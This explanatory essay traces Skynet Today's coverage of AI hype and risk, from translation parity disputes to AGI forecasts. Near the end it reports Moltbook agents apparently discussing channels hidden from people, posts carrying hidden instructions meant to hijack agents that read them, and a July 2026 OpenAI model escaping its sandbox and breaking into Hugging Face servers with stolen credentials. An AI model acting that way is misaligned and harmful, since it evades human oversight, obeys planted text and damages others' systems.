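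Microsoft asked bilingual people to score translations and declared parity when the scores for the machine and for professional translators showed no statistically significant difference. This standard is lenient in one respect, because a test with few judgements can miss a real difference. MITRE's *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity* quotes an expert forecast for 2024 that AI would equal a fluent but untrained person on most types of text in most popular languages. Microsoft set a higher bar by comparing its system with professionals, but its claim was much narrower, covering one kind of text and one direction of translation.

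Skynet Today responded with Sharon Zhou's editorial *Has AI surpassed humans at translation? Not even close!* According to MotaWord's *Machine Translation Ready to Take Over the World?* (May 2019), Zhou's main argument was that neural machine translation was not nearly advanced enough to replace competent human translators. MotaWord sells human translation, so it had reason to like this conclusion. Its article also repeats one of Zhou's examples, in which a concert-goer says "I'm a huge metal fan" and the software's French translation describes the speaker as a large ventilating fan made of metal.

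MotaWord's post also criticises BLEU, an automatic score that measures how closely a machine's output resembles existing human translations. BLEU doesn't check whether a sentence makes sense, and it can penalise a good translation for using different words. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Microsoft's result, which was based on human judges' assessments.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) raised a better objection in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* The judges in the Microsoft study had scored sentences one at a time. Läubli and his colleagues showed raters a human and a machine translation of the same Chinese text, either a single sentence or a whole document, and asked which was better, once for adequacy (whether it kept the meaning) and once for fluency. The raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents.

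For example, "The fan arrived on Tuesday" might refer to a music lover or an electric fan. A judge who sees only that sentence has to accept either French word, but one who has read the previous paragraph about a concert knows that the word for an electric fan is wrong. A system that translates each sentence separately will make such mistakes, and judges will not catch them if they also score each sentence separately. Läubli and colleagues concluded that machine translation had become good enough for these errors to decide which version was better.

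They disputed Microsoft's way of testing, not its data, as MIT Technology Review's *Human translators are still on top for now* pointed out. In 2020 Läubli and others extended the criticism to the choice of raters and the choice of human translations that the machine has to match. RWS's *Evaluating Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* summarises this later criticism. A careless human translation makes parity easier to reach.

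Zhou's narrower argument was sound when she made it, but the headline's "Not even close!" exaggerated in the opposite direction from the coverage it answered. If judges who read one sentence at a time could find no significant difference between a machine and a professional, the machine was at least close on that task.

It also went out of date quickly. In September 2020, researchers from Charles University in Prague and Google published results for CUBBITT, a system that translated news from English into Czech. Their judges saw the sentences in context, which met part of Läubli's objection, and rated the system above a professional agency for adequacy. They still found the human translations more fluent. Slator's *Yes now they claim machines outperform human translation in adequacy* (2020) stressed that the claim covered only news and only adequacy. *Machine Translation Weekly 52* (2020),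 by a former colleague of the Prague team, gives a reason to take the result more seriously than Google's 2016 announcement, which relied on private test sets and was not really confirmed by public contests.

Large language models have since taken over much of the field. According to the University of Edinburgh, they use the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers developed for translation in 2017 and that makes better use of each word's context. A current model can process an entire article before translating the first sentence, so the concert and the fan no longer pose much difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues, who organise the main annual translation contest, subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. For 2025 they chose harder texts, supplied as whole documents, because the older tests had become too easy to separate the best systems.

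A system that matches professional translators on a set of test sentences cannot necessarily do their job unaided, as MITRE said of Microsoft's system. A translator of a contract or a medical leaflet also has to notice when the original is ambiguous, ask the client what it means and take responsibility for the result.

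## How Skynet Today treated AI danger, and what happened later

The regular "Concerns & Hype" section of Skynet Today's digests gives a better idea of how worried it thought people should be about AI in general than its verdicts on single robots and programs do. In five digests covering most of the period from 10 September to 3 December 2018, the writers put 20 stories in that section. Four were about AI in art, music or advertising, three were about jobs, and only two were about human-level or superintelligent AI. The rest included stories about biased hiring software, fake images, patient privacy and weapons.

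The heading grouped real problems with exaggerations, so readers depended on the comment under each story to tell them apart. The comments often did this well. In November 2018, China's state news agency Xinhua introduced an "AI anchor" to read the news. Last Week in AI pointed out that it was a synthetic video of a real newsreader, reading a script written by a person. It added that the technology could still be disconcerting, given China's record of press censorship, and this worry about propaganda was better founded than one about artificial journalists.

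The same digest took patient privacy seriously. DeepMind had gained access to the records of 1.6 million patients of Britain's National Health Service and promised not to share them with Google, which had the same parent company. When Google took over DeepMind's health app, the digest said the move "rightfully" raised concerns, but it also reported Google's assurance that the rules on access had not changed. The digest also covered a story on "killer bots" without scepticism. A Beijing university had chosen 31 teenagers from more than 5,000 candidates for a programme on intelligent weapons, and the digest described this as part of a wider military trend.

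The writers were less consistent about jobs. The September digest by Aryabumi and Arora quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee on the "real AI crisis" of job losses and inequality without objecting. Two weeks later, Last Week in AI's *Skynet This Week #10* (2018) discussed a nine-country survey in which most respondents expected robots to do much of today's human work within 50 years and few expected new jobs to appear. The writers replied that factory machines and computers had created many modern jobs. That is a fair point about the past, but people who worry about AI often doubt that it will follow the same pattern.

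Skynet Today gave bias the most sustained attention. Last Week in AI's *Skynet This Week #11* (2018) covered an Amazon recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those containing words such as "women's". The digest referred readers to a new Skynet Today editorial by Limor Gultchin, "The singularity isn't here yet. Biased AI is." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people in general intelligence. According to the digest, the editorial explained what bias in AI is, why it matters and what people can do about it.

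By mid-2019 the section had moved further in this direction. One issue of Last Week in AI listed nine stories under "Concerns & Hype". Five were about face recognition or policing, and three were about jobs. One of the nine described the dispute over racial bias in Detroit, where police were using thousands of cameras. Some months later, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams.

### Human-level AI and loss of control

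In late 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to prevent harm from AI far more capable than people, decided to stop publishing most of its results. In the clearest comment on loss of control, the digest Last Week in AI called MIRI's stated fear of malicious superintelligent AI "difficult to take seriously". It argued that people's misuse of machine learning was "a current, real issue", unlike superintelligent AI, and that hiding research with potentially malicious uses did not make it safe.

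The comment objects to secrecy and dismisses the danger. The objection has some force, since outsiders cannot check research they never see. But if the results could help people do harm, secrecy might also protect against the misuse that the digest warned about. The dismissal is weaker, because MIRI was worried about future systems. The fact that none existed in 2018 is weak evidence about whether researchers should have started preparing for them.

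The October digest had taken a similar line when it praised an MIT Technology Review article as a "level-headed" account of which risks were more urgent. The passage it quoted said that the idea of machines eliminating humanity rested on "huge assumptions" and was, if anything, a distraction from the effects of existing automation and the concentration of power in the technology industry.

The other story about human-level AI was hopeful. Big Think had reported that "experts" expected human-like AI in 5 to 10 years. Skynet This Week #10 called this over-optimistic because the experts were attending a conference on human-level AI, so they were probably more optimistic than most researchers, and even there 63% gave longer or uncertain estimates. Both points are good criticisms of the headline, which presented a minority view as the consensus, but they don't show that the minority's forecast,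 which covers 2023 to 2028, was wrong.

The writers took some safety research seriously. In the same issue, they recommended a post by DeepMind's new safety team as an easy introduction to technical AI safety. The post divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Facebook's negotiating chatbots had been a harmless example of failed specification, because the researchers wanted good deals in English but at first rewarded only the deals.

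### Did the corrections help or hinder serious warnings?

One can read this record as a sensible choice of priorities. False alarms use up attention, and people who have heard that a chatbot nearly escaped may not care when the police buy unreliable software. A January commentary in Fortune (2018) argued that Terminator scenarios "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI", especially biased data and a lack of diversity in the field. It went further than the digests and said that no credible research supported the doomsday scenarios.

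Others thought such dismissals missed the point. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine. Shermer had argued that AI was not an existential threat, meaning one that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilisation. Torres objected that this argument had little or nothing to do with the problems safety researchers study. On this view, a writer who answers fear of AI by pointing out that a robot is not the Terminator rebuts the weakest version of the fear, and readers may conclude that there is no stronger one. The US think tank Brookings observes that policymakers tend to dismiss concerns about existential risk as overblown and speculative, though it does not attribute this to the Terminator films.

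The digests support the first reading fairly well. They drew readers' attention to privacy, bias and surveillance, and usually corrected a false detail without denying the problem behind it. It is unclear whether this made later warnings more credible, since nobody seems to have measured its effect on Skynet Today's readers.

The second reading is partly right. The website's name and its headline about Boston Dynamics both referred to the Terminator films, but its comments on MIRI and on human-like AI did not. Those comments dismissed or doubted the long-term danger because it was not current. That is a reasonable way to choose stories for a fortnightly news summary, but it works poorly for judging research on prevention, which has to begin before the harm. Concern about AI's current effects is also compatible with concern about its long-term danger. In a 2014 warning that Brookings quotes,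 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

A reference to the Terminator films doesn't always make an argument look foolish. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) explains that he meant machines able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. The phrase drew attention to a practical legal question.

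Both readings assume that frightening stories were a large part of the problem. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, reviews research that gives reason to doubt this. In a 2018 study of British news, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as universities. A later review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, found that most described largely positive coverage with an economic focus.

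An article about a product launch can be accurate, so the 60% does not measure hype. People may also remember a few alarming headlines longer than hundreds of cheerful ones.

The digests also criticised stories that were not frightening. Among their targets were the claim that an album made partly with AI had begun a "new musical era", and Burger King's advertisements "created by artificial intelligence", which people had written. In 2019 many news outlets reported that AI had learned to make scientific discoveries. The program had analysed papers on materials science with word2vec, a technique that measures how similar two words are by comparing the words around them. Last Week in AI explained that the program could suggest materials worth studying, but that a discovery requires more than a list of candidates, and said the reports had "grossly overestimated" the program.

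### The founder changes his mind

Kurenkov told the Super Data Science Podcast that running articles, a newsletter and a podcast together was "a lot", and the team eventually wound down the articles. The newsletter and podcast Last Week in AI are nearly all that remains. Sharon Zhou left the podcast when her start-up took up too much of her time, and Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI works on AI policy, replaced her. The podcast had one or two thousand listeners from 2020 to the end of 2022, but its audience grew to about 20,000 an episode after the release of ChatGPT. By 2024 its regular sections included "policy and safety", a more neutral heading than "Concerns & Hype".

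Scepticism about AGI lasted for some time after ChatGPT's release. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, an editorial for Last Week in AI, Bashir (2023) responded to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how to prepare for AGI. Bashir argued that the models behind ChatGPT still had fundamental limitations that were important barriers to anything one might call AGI. He also suggested dropping the term, because people use it to make vague statements that sound important.

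Kurenkov had held a similar view. He told the Super Data Science Podcast in mid-2024 that a year or two earlier he had thought human-level AI might arrive soon or might take decades. His technical reasons for doubt included the limited amount of text that models could handle at once. Since then, that limit had risen from about 4,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in the original ChatGPT to 250,000 and even a million in newer models. Developers were also making progress on models that handle images and sound, and on agents that work independently for a while instead of answering a single question. With all the money and talent going into the field, he could now "easily see it happening in two or three years".

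The longer limits are some evidence for his view, because he had named a specific obstacle and it had shrunk. The spending is weaker evidence, because it shows how hard companies were trying, and they could still fail. Kurenkov acknowledged that rapid progress can level off, as it had in air travel, and noted that more than a year after GPT-4 its competitors were still at roughly the same level. But he thought it unlikely that progress would flatten at that point.

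Two or three years from mid-2024 is mid-2026 to mid-2027, which falls within the range of 5 to 10 years that his own website had called over-optimistic in 2018. The digest's criticism of the survey was still right, but a reader who remembered only its verdict would have been poorly prepared for the founder's later view.

In an interview with Kurenkov, Jon Krohn said that Kurenkov's co-host, Harris, believes even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity, or much of it, would justify spending resources on prevention. This argument does not depend on AGI being near or disaster being likely, so the digest's comment on MIRI would not have answered it. Kurenkov said he was less worried than Harris but that "we do need those people".

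### The chatbots return on Moltbook

The 2017 story kept circulating after articles had corrected it. USA Today fact-checked it in July 2021, and it came up again in early 2026 because of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, though people can read it. Some agents appeared to discuss setting up encrypted channels that people could not follow. One technology site reported that an AI was calling on others to invent a secret language, and Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity".

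Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers on the Facebook experiment, told Kahn that he felt he was watching the same film again. He said that people wanted to see intention in things that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that this revealed more about people than about the bots.

The mechanisms were different, though. Facebook's agents drifted from English during reinforcement learning, whereas Moltbook's agents ran on large language models whose training had finished, so nothing on the network could change the models. According to Kahn, Moltbook's agents wrote what such a bot would plausibly write on such a website. They had learned from science fiction about scheming machines and from forums where people often ask to continue a conversation in private. Batra called the posts "an echo of an echo of an echo" because, he said, the training text no doubt included the coverage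 of his own experiment.

Some of the posts may not have come from agents. One researcher traced three widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Users could also have told their agents what to write. Once one agent raised a theme, others read its post and continued the theme.

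Moltbook was still unsafe because its agents could use software on their owners' computers, so even an agent that was only imitating a plot could do damage. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to take control of any agent that read them. The security firm Wiz found an open database with 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, which programs use like passwords. Batra called the agent software "a security nightmare" and said he would not install it on any device with sensitive data. The coverage of secret languages drew attention away from a danger that did not require the agents to intend harm, much as the first reading of Skynet Today's work would predict.

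Batra did not rule out AI agents developing private codes in future. Kahn reports that some researchers want reinforcement learning to play a far greater part in training, perhaps with agents that keep learning as they work. If such agents had to cooperate, they might well come to communicate in ways that people would struggle to understand. Kahn cites the OpenAI study by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which agents invented a simple language to coordinate their tasks.

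That study shows that codes can emerge, but its agents lived in a small artificial world and started with no human language. The Facebook experiment is closer to the case Batra has in mind, because its agents started with English and drifted from it. Lewis and colleagues limited the drift mainly by letting only one agent learn. If all the agents learned continuously from one another, none would have a partner whose language stayed fixed, so their developers would need another way to reward readable messages. Neither experiment can show how strongly large language models would drift under those conditions.

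### An alarming story that was true

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and reached the internet. It then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr report that people began to call 22 July "Skynet Day". Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident".

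OpenAI said no incident of this kind had happened before. Researchers who had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence saw it as proof of their point, while others saw it mainly as a sign that AI developers needed stronger defences.

In 2017 the researchers' account discredited the alarming version of events. In this case, OpenAI itself confirmed the central claim, and its model entered another company's servers. The comparison with the films is still an exaggeration. Kellman and Bahr stress that the films' Skynet, which attacks humanity to preserve itself, "is not at hand".

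The digest's comment on MIRI had treated misuse of AI by people as a real danger, but not superintelligent AI. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither category, because OpenAI had not anticipated what its model would do, and the model did not need to be superintelligent to do it. The incident fits better under "assurance", the heading for monitoring and control in the DeepMind post that Skynet Today had recommended in 2018.
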